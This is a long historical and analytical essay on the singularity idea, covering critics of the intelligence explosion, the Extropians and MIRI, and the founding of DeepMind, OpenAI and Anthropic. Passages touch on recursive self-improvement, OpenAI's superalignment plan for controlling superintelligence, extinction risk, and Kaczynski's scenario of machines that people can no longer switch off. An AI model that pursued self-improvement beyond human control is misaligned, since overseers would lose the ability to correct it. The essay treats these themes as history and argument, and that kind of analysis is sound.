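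Research can take more effort as a field advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked steady because companies kept adding people. Machines that could do the research might supply the extra effort because they can be copied, unlike augmented people. Engineers who want to augment people with implants also face the full difficulty of working with the brain as it evolved.

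The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to quantify how increasing difficulty could slow AI self-improvement, in an example quoted by Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI. In the example, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. Naam calculates that this AI could design a successor only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

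The calculation underestimates the AI. A team with an intelligence of 1 has already solved a problem of difficulty 4, so a designer twice as intelligent should manage difficulty 8 in the same time. Its successor would have an intelligence of 2.8, which is 41 per cent more than the designer's. But if each machine gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch, the next gains are 19 per cent and then 9 per cent, and intelligence never exceeds four times the team's. If each machine can build on the last one's work, intelligence grows by the same amount every year, as in the earlier growth model with p at 0. Naam's conclusion still holds after this correction, but it depends on the assumption that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, and nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing minds rises.

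### Experiments that take time

Kelly's objection applies even to a mind of unlimited intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check in the real world that the missing part didn't matter.

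If a new drug takes ten years, with two spent thinking and eight on laboratory work and trials, then even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total to eight years. The same arithmetic limited Licklider's clerical machine, and it holds whether the thinker is a computer or a person with an implant.

A cleverer thinker could, however, choose better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If someone could pick the successes in advance, the same number of trials would yield up to ten times as many medicines, though each trial would take just as long. A cleverer thinker could also get more out of old experiments. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and by 2022 it had predicted some 200 million more. Kelly could reply that AlphaFold couldn't have made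 those predictions without the earlier laboratory work.

The recent successes of AI barely affect his argument. They have been most impressive in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Experiments in AI research are programs, so faster computers speed them up, but training a large model can still occupy a data centre for months. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen within computing while the pace of experiments still limited progress in medicine and physics.

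### Doubts about machines that improve themselves

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is an unusual sceptic because he expects superhuman AI. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) put it 30 or 40 years away. But he doubts that a machine would then redesign itself so well that its intelligence grew exponentially. He suggests that we might instead have to program each advance "painfully ourselves". If he is right, superhuman AI, the central event in Vinge's account, could still arrive without the intelligence explosion Good described.

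Walsh thinks his best argument is that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning. A program that learns to recognise speech does not thereby learn to improve the method that trained it. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had not improved itself and that people had made every advance in its algorithms, but that is no longer true. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best. It sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. By 2026 developers were also using models in many other parts of AI research. The feedback loop that Walsh thought was missing now exists, but a 1 per cent saving in training time is far from runaway improvement.

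He also borrows Vinge's example of a dog, which would not learn to play chess even if it thought faster. Language models have complicated this argument. Since late 2024, developers have trained them to work through a problem at length before answering, and they solve more problems when they have more time. Extra time evidently helps a mind that already has roughly the right abilities, but it would not help the dog, so speed alone would still not produce strong superhumanity.

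Walsh also disputes the idea that human intelligence is a tipping point. Scientists have repeatedly found that people are less special than they thought, and he sees no reason why progress should take off just beyond our level. The natural reply is Good's, that our level matters because people design the machines. Walsh answers that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine smarter than themselves, and that the machine would be clever enough to continue the progress. He is right that these are assumptions, which is why Chalmers stated them as separate premises.

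Walsh applies Hanson's argument to machines when he appeals to diminishing returns. No result from 2025 or 2026 rules out such a slowdown, because even several good improvements do not show how large later ones will be.

Walsh's argument from computational complexity is sound but limited. For some problems, every known method takes twice as long when the problem grows by one item, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Clever methods often avoid the worst case, as Walsh acknowledges. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, though no computer could ever have compared all the routes. A machine could also far outthink people and still find some problems intractable, as Muehlhauser told McDermott. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went through all six of Walsh's arguments in *The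 Singularity May Be Near* (2018), reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. He came to similar conclusions but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

Kelly disputes the idea of superhuman intelligence itself. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, which animals and machines have in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, but nobody calls it superhuman. He also cites an engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything, so specialised minds will outperform a general one.

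Results from the Mathematical Olympiad are evidence against applying Kelly's trade-off too widely. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, which reached the silver-medal standard but took up to three days on some problems. A year later a version of its general-purpose Gemini reached gold within the contest's four and a half hours. The trade-off is real in some fields, such as chess, where specialised programs still beat general models easily. But a machine could overtake people in the abilities that matter for designing machines without being the best at everything.

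Kelly also complained in 2017 that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and that he could find no such growth in what it could do. At least one measure now shows such growth. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of mostly software tasks by how long people took to do them, then found the length of task that each model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly ten times in all. This weakens Kelly's complaint, though success on tidy software tasks is only one of the many abilities he had in mind. Ten doublings are also little evidence about a ceiling that is still a thousand times higher.

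### How slowly people adopt what exists

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an argument that allows for much faster progress in the laboratory than Walsh or Allen expected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. Both brought great change, but over decades and under human direction. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work.

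Factories show why that last stage takes so long. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Organisations also have good reasons for caution. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it independently at a Michigan hospital, a worse result than its developer's own tests had suggested.

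Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the apparently rapid spread of chatbots fits this pattern. An August 2024 survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but the researchers who ran it estimated that the technology assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The best reply is that AI might require businesses to reorganise much less than electricity did. A sufficiently capable AI system could help redesign the workplace around it, which an electric motor could not do, or it could work like a remote employee who already knows how to use the company's software. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from the old ones. And an AI company that uses its models to improve their successors does not have to wait for other industries, such as hospitals, to adopt them.

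Figures from OpenAI show that adoption can be slow and then speed up suddenly. Altman said in August 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its Plus subscribers had been using reasoning models on a given day, although the company had released its first one almost a year earlier. After the launch of GPT-5, which could switch to longer reasoning automatically, the shares quickly rose to 7 and 24 per cent. People had left a better tool unused until it was selected for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is strongest where a software update cannot speed it up, as in a hospital that must retrain its staff and answer for mistakes.

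In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI research rapidly automating itself. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree largely about whether that will happen soon, which the history of electric motors cannot settle.

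## How the idea reached the AI companies

The idea of the singularity spread through California in small magazines, on an email list and at conferences where researchers met investors, well before most of these objections appeared in print. Documents confirm many of the links, but some of the best-known stories each depend on a single person's memory.

### The Extropians

The first group to organise around such ideas called themselves Extropians. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student at the University of Southern California, founded the group. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he renamed himself Max More as a constant reminder to keep improving. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), by an AI researcher who knew several members, describes the group's early history. More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*,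 in 1988. They added an email list in 1991 and a conference in 1994, and by 1997 the magazine had several thousand subscribers.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) called the Extropian movement a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Most members were also radical libertarians. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to live for ever and privatise the oceans and the air.

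Machine minds were one of the movement's many interests, and the magazine covered them alongside life extension, space travel and intelligence augmentation. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* recommends ten books, including Moravec's on robots, Eric Drexler's on nanotechnology and a novel by Ayn Rand. Goertzel's closest friend in the movement, Sasha Chislenko, longed to connect his brain to the internet, but he worked on software that recommends things to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes. He saw it as a way for people to make one another's minds more effective, which is close to what Engelbart had wanted.

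Goertzel explains that Yudkowsky, one of the younger Extropians, thought the best course was to build a computer smarter than people and let it solve the other problems. This gave Extropians a reason to put machine minds first even if they cared more about long life or better brains. Hanson and Bostrom also posted to the Extropians' mailing list, so three of the main writers on superintelligence were debating one another in the 1990s, when hardly any university taught the subject.

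### Vinge's readers and the Whole Earth network

Vinge reached programmers through his fiction before his 1993 paper. His novella *True Names* (1981) is about hackers who hide their real identities in a shared virtual world. It contains both routes to the singularity. The villain is a security program that has grown into something like a mind, and the two heroes briefly become superhuman by taking control of the world's networks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote an afterword for a later edition. Tim May, a former Intel physicist who helped start the Cypherpunks, a group of privacy activists, recommended the story for its treatment of anonymity. Many programmers therefore knew Vinge for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. Yudkowsky was an exception. He has said that a passage he read at sixteen, in a collection of Vinge's stories, decided what he would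 do with his life.

The Whole Earth Review brought Vinge's argument to a different audience. It grew out of the Whole Earth Catalog, which Stewart Brand had started in 1968 to give the counterculture "access to tools". In December that year, Brand worked a camera in Menlo Park for Engelbart's demonstration. The Review's readers already thought of computers as tools for personal freedom, and the historian Fred Turner traces how Brand's circle passed that view on to Silicon Valley in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). Kevin Kelly edited the Review in the late 1980s, before he helped to start Wired. According to Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity*, the editor R. U. Sirius helped to create Mondo 2000, a magazine of computing and psychedelic culture, and later worked at the transhumanist magazine H+.

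Not everyone who published an idea or moved in these circles was a believer. Goertzel lists Kelly among the well-known names behind the Extropians, but Kelly became one of the singularity's most persistent critics.

### Bill Joy's warning

The best-known early warning came from inside the industry, in Bill Joy's essay for Wired, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traces his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would merge with robots. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he promised that people would become nearly immortal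 by merging with robots.

Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people gradually let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He then read Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete people for matter, energy and space. When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a well-known supercomputer designer, Hillis replied that the merger of people and machines would come gradually and that people would get used to it.

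Joy most feared things that might copy themselves, such as a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group with enough knowledge could release one, and it would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous. He expected computers to double in power every 18 months, becoming a million times as powerful by 2030, and thought this would be enough to build the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work.

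Few in the industry did, though people kept reading the essay. *The End of the World*, a reading list by a computer scientist, lists it with Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's book and tells colleagues that they have a responsibility to know about such threats.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

A few months after Joy's essay appeared, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity. The Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

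The word "Friendly" marks the start of the Institute's shift toward safety. Yudkowsky had first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be benevolent, but within about eight months he began to doubt it. He concluded that its makers would have to design its goals carefully, and the announcement about tax status already mentions efforts to persuade other AI projects of this. For several years the Institute tried both to build the machine and to make it safe, but it later concentrated on the mathematics of safety. It sold its name and its conference to Singularity University at the end of 2012 and became MIRI in 2013.

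It chose AI over human augmentation from the start. Yudkowsky knew the case for better brains and brain-computer interfaces, but he thought AI would probably arrive first and could then help develop those technologies.

In the 2000s the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, became an important supporter. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists his foundation among its main donors. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a membership site for people interested in long life, puts the foundation's total gifts at more than $1,627,000. They included $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations. The total is approximate because no better public source breaks it down.

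Larger charities came later and had more doubts. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reported in its blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) that its followers kept asking about the Institute. Two years later, GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, published a long critique complaining that the Institute assumed an AI would be an agent acting on its own goals. He said it neglected "tool AI", which would work more like a map program that suggests a route and lets the driver choose, so the Institute had, in effect, overlooked augmentation. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky went on to lead, nevertheless became the Institute's biggest donor, giving about $15.9 million according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that more than $14.7 million of this had arrived by July 2022.

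### The Summits and the University

The Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 with Thiel's support, and ran one every year until 2012. At the first, Kurzweil spoke about the merger of humans and machines, Bostrom and Yudkowsky about AI, Drexler about nanotechnology and More about transhumanism. Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben also spoke. In 2007 the organisers made AI their theme. In 2010 they advertised a shift towards neuroscience, cognitive enhancement and what Vinge had called intelligence amplification. The Summits therefore gave augmentation much more attention than the Institute's own research did.

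Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, set up Singularity University in 2008. It opened the next year at NASA's Ames site, a few miles from Google, which helped fund it. About 40 students came for a nine-week summer course, and companies later sent executives for shorter ones. The first course had ten tracks. One covered AI and robotics, another combined medicine and neuroscience with human enhancement, and the rest covered subjects such as energy, space and finance. Students had to plan a venture that could help a billion people within ten years. The school spread Kurzweil's belief in exponential technology to many businesspeople, but it did little research on making people smarter or building thinking machines.

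### DeepMind's minute with Thiel

The 2010 Summit in San Francisco did more to advance the idea of thinking machines than any other Summit, though it emphasized human augmentation. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, describes a talk there by Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former computer game designer. Hassabis wanted to build AGI by studying how the brain processes information and giving a program similar methods. He rejected the older method of writing down the rules of thought, and he also thought it a mistake to copy the brain's wiring. His opening slide was the first public use of the name DeepMind.

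Hodson says Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel had said at the previous year's Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long. He later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. His share was about $2.2 million at the exchange rates of the time, more than the reported total of his gifts to the Institute.

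Thiel's investment in DeepMind is better established than the story of how it came about. Hassabis declined to speak to Hodson, whose 25 sources were mostly anonymous. Later accounts, including the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), say that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman was not a party to the DeepMind deal, and he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development to stop.

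Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had older ties to the singularity. He worked for Goertzel's AI company, Webmind, around 2000. In 2008 the Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. In a 2023 interview he said that *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book that had alarmed Joy, first persuaded him that AGI might arrive around 2028. His recollection is probably accurate, because he was already giving that date on his blog in 2009.

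Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, supported both MIRI and DeepMind. In a reply to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had joined only DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Even so, people sometimes describe him as one of its first backers.

### Google hires Kurzweil and buys DeepMind

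Google made two moves towards machine minds in just over a year. The first was hiring Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. According to Kurzweil, the main source for the conversation, he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to invest in a company based on his new book about the brain, and Page had persuaded him to build it at Google. Although Kurzweil was the leading proponent of merging people with machines, his job was to help computers understand language, and his team's work contributed to Gmail's suggested replies.

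In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, for $600 million by Hodson's account. DeepMind's founders negotiated as if AGI were a realistic prospect. An anonymous source familiar with the deal told Hodson that both sides signed an agreement placing any future AGI technology under the control of an ethics board.

Page was interested in AI independently of Kurzweil and DeepMind. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google to be an AI company. Google had also started its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011.

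### Bostrom, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presented these ideas in a respectable form in 2014. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, lists Altman, Bill Gates, Musk and Thiel among those who endorsed Bostrom's book. Bostrom avoided Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's language, and relied on surveys of experts to judge when human-level AI might arrive. Fisher and Severini question how independent those surveys were. About 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised, and people who took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. If so, readers may have been given the singularity movement's own expectations as expert opinion.

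Musk tweeted in August 2014 that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He was already worried about AI before he read it. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, *Elon Musk* (2023), Hassabis had warned him about AI in 2012, and Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Musk often says that he lost faith in Google when Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he watched the argument at a party, also describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Isaacson dates the argument to 2013, but the New York Times dates it to 2015.

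In February 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. At the end of the post's second part, he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Karnofsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Dario Amodei.

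In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supports the view that fear of superintelligence led Altman and Musk to found the company. It is better evidence than anyone's memory because it was written before OpenAI existed.

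OpenAI announced its founding that December as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers, who included Musk, Altman and Thiel, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so most of the pledge never arrived. The other founders had come to AI in different ways. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, was known for his work on neural networks at the University of Toronto, and the prospect of working with him attracted researchers who had no interest in Vinge.

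### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, and his sister Daniela joined later. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when the community of people who took superintelligence seriously was still small. The funder disclosed that Dario was one of its advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he read Kurzweil as a student, but he trained as a physicist and worked on the biology of the brain, and he moved into AI only after neural networks had begun to succeed. Another founder, Benjamin Mann, credits Bostrom's book with turning him towards AI safety. Two other founders, the physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led a 2020 study that measured how language models improve as developers add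 computing power and data, and those measurements were their main reason for expecting rapid progress.

The first investors had closer ties to the older movement. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The second raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates. Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and had come to treat AI as a leading danger. Ordinary venture-capital firms had little part in either round.

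### Did the idea bring the money, or did deep learning?

The sums grew enormously in sixteen years.

| Year | Money | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel's matching gift to the Singularity Institute | $100,000 | Machine mind |
| 2010–11 | DeepMind's first funding | £2 million | Machine mind |
| 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | $600 million | Machine mind |
| 2019 | Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | Machine mind |
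| 2021 | Neuralink's total funding to date | $363 million | Merger |
| 2022 | Anthropic's total funding to April | $704 million | Machine mind |

A rival explanation for this growth is that neural networks started to work. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their teacher Geoffrey Hinton entered a program in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained their program on two graphics cards made for video games. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid for the three men's new company, and Google won with $44 million. DeepMind was sold within weeks of publishing a paper in which its program learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

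Much of the industry invested in AI for reasons unrelated to the singularity. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and later ran Baidu's AI research, compared fear of evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who dismissed talk of an intelligence explosion. Google researchers with no known connection to the movement invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. Speech recognition, image search and advertising gave all these companies enough reason to pay for better neural networks.

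The movement's own funds were tiny by comparison. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, about sixteen times what Open Philanthropy has given MIRI in total. Vinge's argument had also been in print for almost twenty years by 2012 without attracting comparable investment, which suggests that the idea alone was not enough to bring in the money.

Deep learning's success cannot explain why Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind two years before the photograph contest. Hassabis told Fortune that in 2010 "nobody was talking about AI", though DeepMind's goal was already to build AGI. Thiel supplied 70 per cent of its initial funding, when it had no product to sell. Hassabis might have found another investor, but few other investors wanted a singularity. It also cannot explain why Altman and Musk thought the world needed a rival to Google. Google's translation software and photo search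 alarmed nobody, and the two men were worried about what would come next.

A few people seem to have started laboratories devoted to AGI because they believed in the idea, before there was a commercial case for it, and much larger companies seem to have paid for them later because of deep learning. Belief in AGI and progress in deep learning also reinforced each other. Believers were willing to train bigger models than any existing product required, and the better results attracted investors who had never heard of the Extropians.

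Augmentation had no comparable cycle. A software company could test a new neural network in days, sell an imperfect version and spend the income on a larger one. An implant company needed surgeons, volunteers and regulatory approval, and could begin only with patients, so extra money could not speed up its progress as much. Fear of a rival's AGI also helped to produce both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no one founded a second Neuralink out of a similar fear of the first.

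This comparison counts only projects meant to reach superhuman intelligence. By Engelbart's definition, search engines, smartphones and office software are augmentation too, and they earned far more than AI laboratories throughout these years. Apple alone had sales of $394 billion in its 2022 financial year. People bought these products for help with ordinary tasks, and almost nobody bought them to bring about a singularity.

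## What the idea led the industry to expect

Singularity writers gave the founders of the AI laboratories a reason to build thinking machines and a detailed picture of what would happen next. In this picture, a threshold only years away separates the future from the past. Machines take over AI research before any other job. The result is abundance or extinction, and nobody can leave the race to get there. OpenAI and Anthropic have put all of this in writing since 2023, although their leaders now play down the sudden break that mattered most to Vinge.

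### The expectations on paper

OpenAI set out most of these expectations in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They gave themselves four years to learn how to control it. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human level, then use vast computing power to scale up its work on safety. The plan used Good's loop for safety. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so nobody found out whether the plan would have worked.

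In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three have also predicted that AI will help cure most diseases.

Vinge had allowed thirty years for superhuman intelligence, but the heads of the laboratories expected a much shorter wait. In September 2024 Altman wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then would fall in late 2032. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Altman had already given dates for automating OpenAI's research: an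 AI "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028.

If AI improves gradually, a company that is six months behind can still compete. Coming second is fatal only if the winner's machines cross the threshold and improve themselves out of reach. Anthropic made a similar argument to investors in a 2023 pitch document that TechCrunch obtained, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei applied similar reasoning to countries in his January essay. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he expected the critical period for building powerful AI to come while China was still several years behind in making advanced chips.

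### "The Gentle Singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) announced that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Vinge had used the black hole as an image of a future nobody could see into. Altman drew instead on the fact that a traveller who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon but can no longer turn back. He could therefore say that the great change had begun and was "much less weird" than one might expect. In *Past the event horizon*, Kahn (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated argument about it on social media.

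Altman then forecast what lay beyond the event horizon. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights and 2027 to bring robots that could do real-world tasks. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge would have thought such forecasts impossible. Altman used the vocabulary of the event horizon school to express the belief of Kurzweil's school that progress follows a curve people can extend.

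He kept Good's loop in a milder form. AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval" version of recursive self-improvement because people were still doing much of the work. He added two other loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots and the factories that make their chips.

His account of the pace is inconsistent. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is one smooth curve. This is true of an exponential, which looks the same from every date. But he also imagined researchers doing a decade's work in a year, or even a month. A speed-up of 10 or 120 times would bend the line upwards even on a logarithmic chart. The curve might still be smooth, but people living through the change could reasonably call it a break.

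Altman gave much less space here to the danger he had stressed in 2015. In a short plan, he proposed first solving the safety problem of aligning AI with what people want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in a detailed reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, thought it typical of Altman to hype AGI while playing down its arrival.

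### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei had rejected the sudden break more explicitly in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He described two extreme views that he thought were false. One was "the Singularity", in which superior intelligence transforms the world within seconds or days. The other was that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little.

Amodei still begins with a threshold, the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it. This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks, and its owners can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. In Vinge's terms this is mostly weak superhumanity, since the minds are fast and numerous but of a familiar kind. Amodei can make forecasts because he is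 asking what a "country of geniuses" would do, and people know roughly what geniuses do. The question would have no useful answer if the new minds differed from ours as much as ours differ from a dog's.

Amodei accepts most of what Kelly said about experiments, and adds that chaotic systems are unpredictable however clever the predictor. Laws and habits also slow progress, and some physical limits are absolute. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Faster thinking alone could not do this, because the experiments would still take time.

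His case depends on making many discoveries at once. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks many of these discoveries are independent, so ten teams could pursue ten in parallel. He also thinks a lack of talent limits them, because the same few people make them repeatedly and they often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

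The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. After a discovery, it is easy to see that a cleverer person could have made it sooner, and easy to forget the equally promising ideas that failed in the laboratory. Running ten times as many projects would also need far more laboratory animals and patients, unless AI found ways to do without them.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" mentions Good's argument only in a footnote. Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but he thought this would matter less than people imagined, because things other than intelligence would limit AI's effect on the world. Within two years he no longer treated the argument as a minor point.

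### What remains of augmentation

The companies still promise tools that extend people's abilities. Altman wrote that one person in 2030 would be able to do far more than one person could in 2020. In his essay, he also mentioned high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces, but as something AI research might produce, which would make the merger of people and machines a result of machine intelligence.

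Mark Zuckerberg made augmentation Meta's main selling point in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025. He contrasted Meta with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work, and promised everyone a superintelligence that would serve their own goals, perhaps through glasses. This product comes from Engelbart's tradition. But Zuckerberg also reported glimpses of AI systems improving themselves and called the rest of the decade decisive, a timetable that comes from Good's tradition.

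Amodei treats augmentation as a stage, as Licklider did. While AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, he expects the other 10 per cent to keep people employed and make them far more productive. If the machine's share takes no time, a person can do ten times as much work, or a hundred times as much once AI can do 99 per cent. When AI can do the whole job, it no longer requires a person. Even then, Amodei thinks people might keep an economic role for a while if machines remain costly for some tasks, but not in the long run.

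### Can anyone leave the race?

Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent the singularity. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

For years the industry behaved as he predicted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No major laboratory announced such a pause, and Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company, xAI, that year.

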